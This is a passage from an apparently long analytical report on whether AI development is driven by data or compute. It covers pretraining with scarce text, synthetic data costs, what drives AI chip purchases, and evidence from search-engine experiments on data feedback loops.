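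Developers can usefully repeat text more times when only part of the training data is scarce. Sedova's team, mostly at Apple, ran more than 2,000 experiments that mixed a small amount of scarce text, such as German or mathematics, with plentiful English web text. The best results came from up to 15 to 20 passes over the scarce text, because the model trained on fresh material in between. The team also found that filtering too strictly for quality can make a model worse. After 30 billion tokens of training, repeating the best 1% of a web collection gave a loss of 2.80 (lower is better), while using roughly the best 10% gave 2.33.

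### Regularisation and ensembles

Kim and colleagues at Stanford University asked what a developer should do with a fixed amount of text and no limit on compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, the lowest loss they could reach was 3.75, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

They first changed the weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so that a parameter stays large only if the text keeps pushing it there. This is a form of regularisation, the general name for measures against overfitting. Developers usually set weight decay at 0.1. The best value for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times higher, with eight passes over the text. Larger models then did better all the way up to 140 times the size that balanced training would suggest. The results followed the curve

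L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions. The 3.43 is the asymptote, which is the loss that the model would approach if its size grew without limit.

Next they tried ensembles, training several models on the same text with different random starting values and example orders, then averaging their outputs. This probably helps because each model picks up different features of the text. With members of 300 million parameters, the asymptote for an unlimited number of members was 3.34, better than the asymptote for a single model. It fell to 3.27 when each member got more passes over the text and less weight decay, and to 3.17 when both the number and the size of the members were unlimited.

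To express these gains as savings in data, they measured how much text the ordinary method would need to reach the same loss.

| Method, on 200 million tokens | Asymptote | Data saving at the asymptote | Best saving in a model they trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, one model | 3.43 | 2.29 times | 2.09 times |
| Strong weight decay and an ensemble | 3.17 | 5.17 times | 3.75 times |

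The widely quoted figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size. The 3.75 figure comes from a real ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. Kim and colleagues repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found savings of about the same size.

An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, since every member has to process every token. The team avoided most of this with distillation. They generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, which had a combined loss of 3.32, and trained a new model of the same size on a mix of this text and the original data. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size. It kept 83% of the ensemble's gain and needed an eighth of the compute to run.

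Kim and colleagues report a much larger saving, 17.5 times, for a different task. They further trained Llama 3.2, an existing model with 3 billion parameters, on 4 billion tokens of mathematics. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three sets of maths problems, while one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens, with another team's settings, averaged 39.2%. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because processing the text in smaller batches had already raised the score on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the model with all the data was trained without that change. Strong weight decay, the main remedy in the first experiment, didn't help here.

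In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) went further in substituting compute for data. They trained a model of 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens and saved a copy after every two passes. After the first few copies, each new one learned partly by imitating the one before. The final system combined the copies, weighting them to suit a separate sample of text. With 256 passes in total, it did as well as an ordinary method would with 12 times the data. Increasing the total to 960 passes, nearly four times the compute, raised that figure only to 12.9.

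The developer in this example does without 92% of the text a balanced run would need, but uses roughly 2,000 times as much compute. By the 6ND rule, 960 passes take about 10²¹ FLOP, even before counting the extra compute for imitation. A balanced run on 12.9 times as much text would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Compute can replace data, but nobody would choose to use this much more of it if more text of the same kind were free.

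New text is also still valuable when developers use these methods. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained with strong weight decay on 100 to 400 million unique tokens. Having less text hurt larger models more, whereas the Chinchilla scaling law predicts that it hurts models of every size equally. Also training the models on copies of the text with random words hidden made up for some of this harm. This took extra compute and was worth about as much as having 1.3 times the data. A developer that has spent heavily on a large model therefore has more reason than others to want new text, even if compute can partly replace it.

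### Generating new examples

The methods so far get more out of existing text. A developer can also use a model to generate new training data, which works best when a computer can check the result. For programming, the model writes many solutions to a problem, and the developer tests each one and keeps those that pass. The same method works for mathematics problems with known answers. Epoch AI explains that checking an answer is often easier than producing it, so the accepted solutions can be better than what the model usually writes. Training on them improves the model, which can then attempt harder problems.

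Reinforcement learning uses the same cycle inside training, with a checker that scores each attempt. The attempts are the training data, and the developer has to pay for them in compute. Suppose that it keeps only successful attempts and that a share s of them succeed. Generation takes 2N FLOP per token and training takes 6N, so each token of accepted data costs

2N/s + 6N

If half the attempts succeed, the compute needed is 10N, compared with 6N for text the developer already has. If one in a hundred succeeds, it is 206N, about 34 times as much as for existing text. The model has the most to learn from hard problems, which also require the most chips. Some methods reduce the compute needed by learning from failed attempts as well.

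Epoch AI's rough estimate is that training a model only on generated text doubles the compute needed for the run. The estimate assumes that the developer trains the new model with ten times the compute of its current one, and that the text has to be better than what the current model normally writes. Epoch AI had found that letting a model reason step by step improves its answers about as much as ten times the training compute, and takes ten times the computation per answer. Generating each training token would then take 20 FLOP per parameter of the current model. The new model would have about 3.2 times as many parameters, so training on each token would take 6 × 3.2, or about 19 FLOP per parameter of the current model, nearly the same as generating it. Generating data can take a far larger share of the compute in a closed world like a board game. DeepMind spent about 100 times as much compute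 on simulated games for AlphaGo Zero, its Go-playing program, as on training the program itself.

The estimate depends on generated text being as good as human text from a better source, and in 2024 Epoch AI knew of no frontier developer that had achieved this for the main phase of training. Models that learn mostly from other models' output can get worse or stop improving, a problem called model collapse. Kim and colleagues avoided it by mixing generated text with the original. They found that a model could outperform its own teacher of the same size, with a loss of about 3.43 rather than 3.57. This is one of the few clean measurements of how much generated text helps when it adds no new information, but it covers only ordinary web text at a very small scale. Published scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain rare, so nobody outside the leading companies can say how much data a given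 amount of practice replaces.

Imperfect checking is a harder limit. If a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, about 1% of the accepted data is wrong when half the model's attempts are correct, but about half is wrong when only one attempt in a hundred is correct. Generating more attempts doesn't help, because accepted wrong answers increase in proportion to right ones. The developer needs a better checker, which is easy to build for arithmetic but much harder for legal advice or history. Developers can use another model as the checker, and Epoch AI thought this might extend the method to essays and research papers, but that model's judgement then limits the quality of the data.

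Generated data doesn't remove the need for human data. Reinforcement learning needs problems and ways to score them, and developers pay experts to write both, so good tasks become scarce rather than text.

### From small experiments to frontier runs

Nearly all these measurements come from models thousands of times smaller than the leading ones, and the number of passes over the data that suits a small model can be wrong for a large one. Wang and Kanamori (2026) showed this in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, using 100 million tokens of specialised text, such as court opinions or mathematics, mixed with general web text. On mathematical text, a model with 50 million parameters did better with 16 passes than with eight. At 520 million parameters, eight passes gave a loss about 0.5 lower than 16 did and used half the compute. On court opinions,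 copying the best setting from an 80-million-parameter model would have raised the larger model's loss by 2.5, enough to ruin it.

*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, by Li, Gu and colleagues at Tsinghua University and ByteDance (2026), seems to contradict this. In their experiments, the best number of passes rose slightly as models grew, so a small trial gave a safe estimate. The results differ because Li, Gu and colleagues trained larger models on proportionally more text, including more of the scarce part, while Wang and Kanamori kept the scarce part fixed. Sedova's team found both tendencies in one set of experiments, where the best number of passes rose with the length of training and fell with the size of the model.

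A frontier developer's models keep growing while its stock of good text hardly does, which is closer to the situation that Wang and Kanamori studied. Li, Gu and colleagues found that the share of scarce text made little difference, but they varied it only fourfold. Small trials can still narrow the choice of settings. When Wang and Kanamori combined results from three small model sizes, they could narrow seven settings to three that included the best one for the larger model.

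Repeating data may also work less well for frontier models, many of which are sparse mixture-of-experts models that use only some of their parameters for each token. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) finds that these models overfit more on repeated text than dense models do. Strong dropout, which switches off random parts of the model during training, can reverse this result, even at 64 repetitions. But an earlier study cited by Li, Gu and colleagues found that sparse models benefit from more passes over the data than dense ones do, so the question is unsettled even at small scale.

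The amount of compute required is a bigger obstacle than any of these. If model size grows in proportion to the amount of training text, compute grows with the square of that amount. Scaling Kim and colleagues' best single model up to 10 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, almost 70 times as much as Grok 4. The *q0* method would take about 10³¹ FLOP, or 20,000 times as much as Grok 4. At the current growth rate of fivefold a year, going from Grok 4's training compute to these levels would take more than two years for the single model and more than six for *q0*.

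Separate teams found that strong regularisation helps models learn more from limited text, so the general lesson probably carries over, though the exact savings may not. The most powerful methods are not yet practical for a whole frontier training set, but developers can use them on its small, valuable parts, such as mathematics, code or a less common language. The experiments with mixed text suggest that repetition also works best on these parts.

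### Whether this favours data or compute

Compute is a good replacement for data when the developer has already used the suitable text, when more would be expensive, and when the dataset is small. A rough calculation shows how much price and dataset size matter. At the price of compute used in the previous section, the 10²¹ FLOP for *q0* would cost about $4,000. The method saved the equivalent of 1.2 billion tokens, which would cost about $50 million at the price HarperCollins charges for books. But the cost of compute grows with the square of the dataset's size, while the cost of licences grows in proportion to it. If the method still cut the data needed by a factor of 12.9, licences would be cheaper for datasets above about 1.3 trillion tokens, or above about 13 billion if text cost a hundredth as much.

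This gives an advantage to companies with many chips, because they can go further up that curve. It also weakens companies that own data, because a publisher can't charge much more for its archive than a developer would spend on doing without it. That limit may be low for programming and mathematics, where a developer can produce and check its own examples. It is much higher for private records and for subjects in which nobody can check answers automatically, so the owners of that data keep most of their bargaining power. Villalobos and colleagues expected that a real shortage would push developers to spend more on data than on compute, the reverse of what they did in 2024.

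At small scale, few organisations are short of compute. A hospital or university with 100 million tokens of specialised text could afford the $4,000. If it wants a good model for one field, the methods in this section would let it get far more from its own data without a frontier developer's budget. But a company that wants the best general model needs many times more chips for each further saving in data.

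## What drives purchases of AI chips

The second link of the argument is that developers buy more hardware because they have more data to train on. Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of AI chips from all major designers has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while the stock of public text grows by at most 10% a year. Companies use AI chips for many purposes, and most are never used for the kind of training run that the Chinchilla law describes.

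### How fast the stock is growing

Researchers usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Buyers need time to install the chips, so only about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. The stock of chips roughly tripled during 2025.

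Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the AI chip capacity companies added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, but has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually grow about 2.5 times a year too.

Spending rises more slowly than capacity. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have increased their capital spending (on buildings and equipment) by about 70% a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It reached nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, which uses financial filings because the companies define capital spending differently in their announcements. The same companies without Oracle spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend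 $720 to $740 billion in the full year, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). These totals include some assets unrelated to AI.

A dollar buys about 30% more computation each year, so 70% more spending buys about 2.2 times as much. This accounts for most of the 2.5-fold growth in capacity, and the rest may come from AI chips taking a larger share of capital budgets. Part of the growth therefore comes from better chips, regardless of why buyers want them.

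In 2026, purchases also depend on how many chips factories can make. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes chip production as a binding constraint because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. High-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory made mostly by three companies, was perhaps the tightest bottleneck in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion in October, and Fitzgerald reports that it did so because of late deliveries from other companies.

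When factories can't produce more chips, extra demand raises prices instead of the number sold. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly cost of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% in the first months of the year. In the short run, a developer that wants more compute because it has found more data will mostly take chips from other buyers. More data could therefore lead a single company to buy more chips and still explain very little about total purchases.

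### What the chips do

The final training run for a model uses a small part of a developer's compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated this part for OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their spending to list their shares in Hong Kong. They compared each company's research and development compute spending with the estimated cost of training the models it released about three months later. The table combines their results with Epoch AI's other estimates.

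| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share of R&D compute for final runs | Other compute, mostly inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $2 billion |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about $8 billion | | about $8 billion |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | | $2.7 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | |

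The rest of the R&D compute goes to trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that are never released. The shares are rough. MiniMax's, for example, falls to about 12% (range 6 to 24%) without its video models. They are also shares of spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs would probably make up a larger share of the computation performed.

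R&D fell from about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 to half in 2025. The market research firm Dell'Oro saw a similar shift across the industry, from training towards inference, according to Lightwave's *Hyperscaler data center capex jumped 57% in 2025 as AI deployments accelerated*. This shift may since have reversed. In *Dylan Patel* (Patel, 2026), an August interview, the founder of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis describes leading developers moving compute back from inference to R&D because they expect AI to speed up their own research.

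Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Cloud customers, smaller developers, recommendation systems, and models for images, biology and robotics probably used much of the rest, though nobody has a full breakdown.

These figures give a rough size for the part of the market that the second link most directly describes. If the five developers used half of the world's AI compute, devoted 60% of that to R&D as Anthropic did in 2025, and put 10% of the R&D compute into final runs, those runs used about 3% of the world's AI compute. With MiniMax's ratio of final-run to R&D compute, the share would be 7%.

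A developer that plans a larger model needs larger trial runs as well as a larger final run, so more data could raise spending on both. Counting all of the five developers' R&D would raise the share to about 30%. But many experiments test new designs or training methods that don't require new data, and some R&D compute is used to make synthetic data, which developers need more of when other data is scarce.

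The amount of text in training runs has grown from Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022 to 36 trillion in the European Commission's more recent example. This growth is not clear support for the second link, because having more chips could just as well have led developers to use more data. Most of the text was already on the web, and developers used more of it once they could afford the compute to process it, which is how a compute-bound developer behaves when it gets more chips.

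### Recommendation systems

The best case for the second link comes from the systems that choose what people see on social media, video sites and online shops. Unlike public text, their training data grows with use because it records what users do.

Suppose someone scrolls past one video and watches the next to the end. The app records both events, along with the person's earlier actions and some facts about the videos. Each record is a training example that already includes the right answer. The model takes the history and a video as input and outputs the probability of each possible response. If the model gives a probability of 0.3 that the person will finish the video, the loss is 1.2 when they do and 0.36 when they don't, by the same logarithmic rule as for a language model. The trained model then estimates the responses to many candidate videos, the app shows the highest-ranked ones,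 and the user's reaction becomes a new example.

Data can raise demand for compute for recommendation models in several ways. More records can support a larger model, as in the Chinchilla law. A longer history for each user takes more computation to process. Old records also lose value as tastes change and new posts replace old ones, so the company has to keep retraining its models. Meta's recommendation models are now large transformers, the same basic design that chatbots use, and the company trains them on thousands of chips.

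Meta's recommendation and advertising systems are usually estimated to have used about half of its AI chips in mid-2025, but the estimate has a weak source. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) traces a figure of 50 to 60% to offhand remarks by industry analysts on a podcast. Other evidence is broadly consistent with it. SemiAnalysis attributes roughly half of the compute Meta added in 2025 to Meta Superintelligence Labs, its frontier AI division. Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending would go to its core business, though this includes spending on things other than AI. Epoch AI estimates the AI division's share at 52% at the end of 2025, with a range of 33 to 81%. That leaves about 830,000 H100-equivalents for recommendations and advertising, or 5% of the world's running AI chips.

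Google's advertising business is about as large as Meta's, but its chip use is harder to break down by purpose. About half of its AI compute serves its cloud business, and Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind uses 57% of the other half. That leaves about 730,000 H100-equivalents for recommendations, advertising, translation, maps and other services. On these estimates, Meta and Google together use about 10% of the world's running AI chips for such purposes. Other companies, such as Amazon and ByteDance, also run large recommendation systems, so the worldwide share is probably higher.

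Meta has a clear commercial reason to buy these chips. It credited AI recommendations with much of a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook over a year, and much of a 30% rise in time spent on Instagram videos. It sells over $200 billion of advertising a year. Renting 830,000 H100-equivalents at the $1.34 an hour each that Epoch AI assumes would cost a little under $10 billion a year. A 5% increase in Meta's advertising revenue would cover that.

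It is less clear how much of this demand comes from data, because each view of a video both adds a record to the training data and requires the system to make a prediction, which also takes compute. Meta makes trillions of recommendations a day. If it gained users but deleted all their records, it would still need more chips. Meta may also be compute-bound, in which case extra records would not lead it to buy more chips. User data therefore accounts for at most the half of Meta's chips that serve recommendations.

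### Paying customers, experiments and expected profit

A simpler explanation for chip purchases is that people pay to use chatbots and coding assistants. In 2025 Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on compute and had revenue of $4.5 billion, about 66 cents for each dollar of compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure and took in $16.3 billion, or $1.82 for each dollar spent. Dylan Patel puts the cost of compute at $10 to $15 million per megawatt of data-centre capacity, and says Anthropic's revenue has gone as high as $50 million per megawatt. A company in this position has reason to rent every chip it can get, even if it never trains on more data.

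Much of the new demand is for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks such as writing and testing a program. Agents use many more tokens than a chatbot answering a single question. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its general computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Installed chips have therefore improved faster at running agents than at plain arithmetic. This fits with buyers caring most about inference, although they may simply be buying the newest chips. Cloud companies that rent out chips have seen the same demand. Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, describes strong growth in Alphabet's and Microsoft's cloud businesses and rising infrastructure costs at both.

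Research also drives demand for chips, and that demand can grow without new customers or new data. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing for its share sale as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic would otherwise lose to its rivals. A developer that believes this will want chips for experiments as long as it can pay for them.

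Current revenue explains only part of this spending. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so at that pace the commitments would last about 20 years. They make sense only if the company expects to grow many times larger. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple what it spent in 2025. Epoch AI also found that if capital spending by the five largest data centre builders stays on trend, it will use up all the cash their operations bring in.

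These explanations overlap with the one based on data. Investors may expect large profits partly because they think user data will keep the leaders ahead, and a better recommendation system earns money from advertisers. The overlap also makes it hard to test Hao and Merrill's prediction that a firm short of data should cut its training budget. Total spending on chips has kept rising, but their prediction covers only final training runs, which a company could cut while buying more chips for other uses.

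### How to tell the explanations apart

The best evidence would come from a developer whose supply of data changed while its customers stayed the same. For example, a court might bar it from using a large archive, or a privacy law might limit which clicks its app can record while people go on using the app. The developer should then want fewer chips if data and compute are complements, and more if it uses compute to make up for missing data. Researchers would have to look at that developer's orders, or at the price it is willing to pay, because factory output determines how many chips are sold worldwide as long as chips are scarce.

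Quarterly accounts from the developers would help too, if they listed unique training tokens, compute for final runs, compute for experiments, and tokens served to customers. Each explanation implies a different pattern:

- If paying customers drive demand, chip orders should follow the number of tokens served, even in quarters when the training data doesn't change.
- If research drives it, R&D compute should grow while data and use are flat.
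- If it rests on expected profit, orders should fall when borrowing becomes harder, although people use the products as much as before.
- If data drives it, larger orders should follow new datasets, and final runs and their trial runs should take a growing share of compute.

The R&D share of OpenAI's compute fell between 2024 and 2025, which counts against data as the main cause of chip purchases in that period. Anthropic's revenue and compute spending have both risen steeply, as they would if customer demand were the main cause, but this is weaker evidence. A company that is short of chips can't serve everyone who wants its product, so more compute also produces more revenue.

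At the end of 2025, recommendations and similar services at Meta and Google used about 10% of the world's running AI chips, and final training runs at the five leading developers used 3 to 7%. More data is a plausible direct reason for buying chips for both uses, so a rough upper estimate of the share it explains is 13 to 17%. Adding all the experiments at the five developers would bring the total to about 40%, but much of that work has little to do with the amount of data. The estimate also leaves out smaller developers and other companies' recommendation systems.

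Even where data matters, its effect on purchases is probably weak. Under the rough fourth-root rule from the Chinchilla law, a developer limited by data needs only about 2.5% more compute when its supply of text grows by 10%. Its text would have to grow about 35-fold every year to justify multiplying its compute by 2.5 every year. Growth in public text can therefore explain almost none of the yearly growth in AI chips. Growth in user data explains some of it, mainly through recommendation systems, but a share above a fifth would be hard to defend on present evidence.

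## Whether use of AI products yields data that improves them

The third link of the argument is meant to cover all AI products, but most of them, unlike recommendation systems, do not turn every use into a training example. For the link to hold, people's use has to leave records that a developer can train on, training on those records has to improve the product, and the improvement has to bring in more use. Even if all three steps happen, the feedback loop can be weak. If 10% more use yields data that attracts only another 0.1%, each round adds a hundredth of the round before, and use grows by about 10.1% in total.

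Economists have worked out when such a loop could take off, and researchers have run good experiments on it using search engines. The evidence on language models is much more limited.

### Why returns to data can rise and then fall

*A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026) treats data as information that a firm gets from its own sales and uses to make forecasts. For example, a shop that sells more coats learns more about which coats people will want next. In the model, a firm chooses how to make its product, while the best method drifts over time. The further the firm's method is from the best one, the worse its product.

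They measure a firm's knowledge by the precision of its forecast, Ω, which is one divided by the expected squared error. In the simplest version, the expected quality of the product is

quality = Ā − 1/Ω − σ²

Ā is the highest possible quality, and σ² is the harm from random events that no amount of data can predict. Raising Ω from 1 to 2 improves quality by 0.5, but raising it from 10 to 11 improves quality by only 0.009.

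On its own, this formula gives falling returns. But a firm with a better product earns more on each unit, so it produces more, and each sale adds data. While a firm has little data, this feedback can outweigh the falling value of each observation, and the firm's knowledge grows faster and faster. Growth slows later, partly because old data loses its value as conditions change. If a firm learned nothing new for a period, its knowledge would change from Ω to

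Ω/(ρ² + v × Ω)

where ρ measures how persistent conditions are and v how much they shift. With the values that Farboodi and Veldkamp use for the US economy (0.98 for ρ and 0.0026 for v), a firm with an Ω of 100 would lose 18% of it and a firm with 200 would lose 32%. The firm with twice the knowledge has to replace more than three times as much just to stay where it is.

The result is an S-shaped path. A new firm with little data may stay small for a long time, or sell at a loss to collect data. Farboodi and Veldkamp compare this with Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion in its early years. They prove the S-shape only for a single newcomer among established firms, and only under certain conditions, such as a low cost of adopting data technology. Under other conditions, returns fall from the start. The same happens in their simulation of an industry whose firms all grow together, because good products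 are scarce at first and even firms with little data can sell at high prices. A firm that enters later faces lower prices and rivals whose products are already good, which is a reason to expect early leaders to keep an advantage, at least for a while.

Better forecasts alone cannot keep a firm growing in the long run, because even a perfect forecast can improve a product only by a limited amount. Farboodi and Veldkamp estimate that infinite data would have made US output almost 30% higher in 2003 but only 12% higher in 2018, because by then firms had already collected much of the useful data. They make an exception for data that helps firms invent better technology, which can sustain growth. This exception might apply to a developer that uses records of its customers' work to build better AI, but their estimates don't cover that case.

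Their model also can't show whether one firm would take over a market, because every firm in it is too small to affect prices. Konishi (2026), in *Data Economy and Market Concentration in a Model of Firm Dynamics*, comes closer to answering this by adding the same feedback to a standard model in which firms enter, grow and close. As firms get better at using data, the largest firms' share of sales first rises and then falls. Large firms gain most at first because they have the most transactions to learn from. Once data technology is good enough, falling returns dominate and they lose their advantage. The number of new firms also rises and then falls, which strengthens the pattern because the largest firms' share is higher when many of the others are small and young.

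Konishi's curve makes it hard to predict concentration from a feedback loop alone. The same improvement in data technology could help the leaders in one industry and their smaller rivals in another, depending on how much the firms already know. Konishi fitted the model to firms in general, so it doesn't show which side of the peak AI developers are on.

### Learning across users and within one user

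The kind of learning matters as well as the amount. Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, distinguish learning across users, which improves the product for everyone, from learning within one user, which improves it only for the person who supplied the data. Google Maps learns across users, because each driver's speed helps predict traffic for the others. A smart thermostat learns mostly within one user, because one household's preferred temperature is of little use to its neighbours. A chatbot can do both. Remembering someone's job and writing style helps only that person, but everyone benefits if the developer uses thousands of complaints to correct a common mistake.

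Within-user learning helps a company keep its customers, since they would have to start again with a competitor, but it doesn't help win new ones. Across-user learning is therefore more important to the argument about concentration, although the two have a stronger effect together than either has alone. A person who expects to stay with a product for years has reason to choose the one that everybody else will choose, because it will improve the most.

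Hagiu and Wright's 2020 working paper derives an exact condition for which company wins. An incumbent and an entrant compete on price for the same customers in each period. A company's product is worth s without any learning, and f(N) is the value that learning adds after the company has served the market for N periods. δ is the weight that companies give to the next period compared with the present one. With across-user learning, the winner is the company with the higher value of

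s + (1 − δ) × [f(N) + δ × f(N + 1) + δ² × f(N + 2) + …]

The second part is a weighted average of the value that learning would add, now and later, if the company served all customers from now on. It includes both what the company already knows and what it can still learn.

Suppose that δ is 0.9 and that the incumbent has learned all it can, which adds 10 to the value of its product. The table shows how much better an entrant's product would have to be in other ways if the entrant started with no data.

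| How learning adds value to the entrant's product | Weighted average | Advantage needed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 10 after one period, then no more | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 in each period, up to 10 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| 2 in each period, up to 20 | 11.7 | none |

The first two entrants could eventually learn as much as the incumbent, but to get the chance, the slower one needs an advantage four times as large as the faster one does. The third wins with no data because it has a better algorithm and will learn more from the same customers.

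That result depends on prices. The third entrant wins by selling cheaply until it has learned enough, so it needs investors to cover its early losses. If both products had to be free, customers would compare only what they could get today, and all three entrants would need an advantage of 10. Free chatbots are partly in this position, although a developer can still attract people by offering a more expensive model or higher usage limits.

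A learning curve for technical accuracy can also be misleading. In *Is knowledge power?*, an article for a wider audience, Hagiu and Wright give the example of a driver-assistance system that needs moderate use to reach 90% accuracy and far more to reach 99.99%. The last few percentage points are worth the most to the driver because they determine whether the car is safe, even though nearly all the learning seems to happen early on a chart. Where rare cases matter this much, a company with more data can keep its lead even if each extra record adds little accuracy.

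### Experiments with search engines

In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) tested whether data on past users' clicks improves search results at Cliqz, a small search engine based in Munich. They selected 5,000 queries, ranging from very common to very rare. On one night in April 2020, Cliqz produced results for each query using 12 different amounts of past click data, from 0.1% of its records to all of them, without changing its algorithm. Nearly 600 people then rated the results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing where the results came from.

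For common queries, the quality of Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20% of its data, and the results were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, quality was much lower and was still improving when Cliqz used all its data, while Google's results were only slightly worse than for common queries. Each rare query came up only about once a week, but together they made up 74% of the traffic, so Cliqz fell behind Google on most searches.

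The experiment shows that more data caused better results, but the size of the effect on rare queries is uncertain. To imitate having half the data, Klein and colleagues halved the number of recorded clicks for each result and rounded down. This exaggerates the loss, because a result with a single click lost its whole record, whereas a search engine with half the users would still have seen about half of such clicks. However, they did not retrain the algorithm on the smaller datasets, and retraining would probably have made the results worse. They consider their estimates conservative for this reason, but the estimates could be too high or too low.

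The share of rare queries also depends on the size of the search engine, since a query that comes up once a week among Cliqz's users may be common on Google. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, found that 38.7% of searches on Microsoft's Bing were for queries entered fewer than 100 times in a year. That share is still large, but a large second-placed company has too little data on a smaller share of its traffic than a newcomer does.

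Personal histories can make data from other people more useful. Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, studied Yahoo logs of about 80 million searches by 29 million users over 32 days in 2010. A 2019 draft of the paper gives details. They measured quality by the share of searches that ended with a click on the top result. For queries that started with a share of 25% and then received 10,000 searches, the share rose by about 8 percentage points if the people searching had long histories with Yahoo, and by 4.8 points if they had short ones.

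One explanation is that a click is more informative when the search engine can identify the user. If that user usually searches for recipes, for example, the company can use their clicks to learn which results suit cooks. This would give a company with a large, loyal user base an advantage in both kinds of learning. But Schäfer and Sapi observed searches without assigning histories at random, so queries from frequent users may simply have been easier to improve.

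A field experiment in China shows how quickly a smaller company can make up for missing data. Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, worked with a company whose search product had about 100 million monthly users. The company suggested searches as people typed, combining its own suggestions with some from the country's leading search engine. For 108 days, it removed the leader's suggestions for some users, chosen at random from a group of 2.3 million.

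On average, those users clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often. The loss was 8 to 9% in the first three weeks and about 4% in the last few, and it shrank most for queries on which the company had gathered more searches of its own. Lei and colleagues conclude that relying on the leader had slowed the company's own learning. Here, data from use clearly helped the smaller company catch up with the leader. It could do so because it already had a very large number of users, which most entrants don't.

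### Whether better results bring more users

The loop also requires users to notice an improvement and switch. Allcott and colleagues tested this step with 2,354 American desktop users, nearly all of whom used Google for most of their searches. They asked one group to choose a search engine and helped them set it up. Only 1.2% of the Google users chose Bing. They offered another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% of the Google users accepted. A third of those who accepted chose to stay with Bing afterwards, often because it was better than they had expected.

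To make Bing's results worse, the researchers reversed their order for some of the people they had paid to use it. Participants noticed that the results were less relevant, but Bing's share of users fell by only an estimated 3.4 percentage points, and the true fall could have been anything from zero to about nine. If quality can drop this much with so little effect on people's choices, a small gain from better data won't attract many users.

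To measure how much data improves search results, Allcott and colleagues followed for a year 43,991 queries that were new to Bing. They used only the changes in clicks that came from Bing changing its top result, because different people search for a topic once it is no longer news. They estimate that each doubling of the number of past searches raises the share of people who click on the top result by about half a percentage point, and that this share would rise from 23.5% to 24.8% if Bing had Google's click data as well as its own.

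They then combined the two estimates in a model of the market. Giving Bing access to Google's data would leave Google's share unchanged, after rounding, at 88.9%. Removing misperceptions, inattention and the effort of switching would raise Bing's share from 11% to 24%, and also sharing Google's data would change that by less than half a percentage point. The data loop strengthened the effects of other changes on market share by only about 1%, so if a new policy moved ten percentage points of the market to Bing, the extra data would add roughly another tenth of a point.

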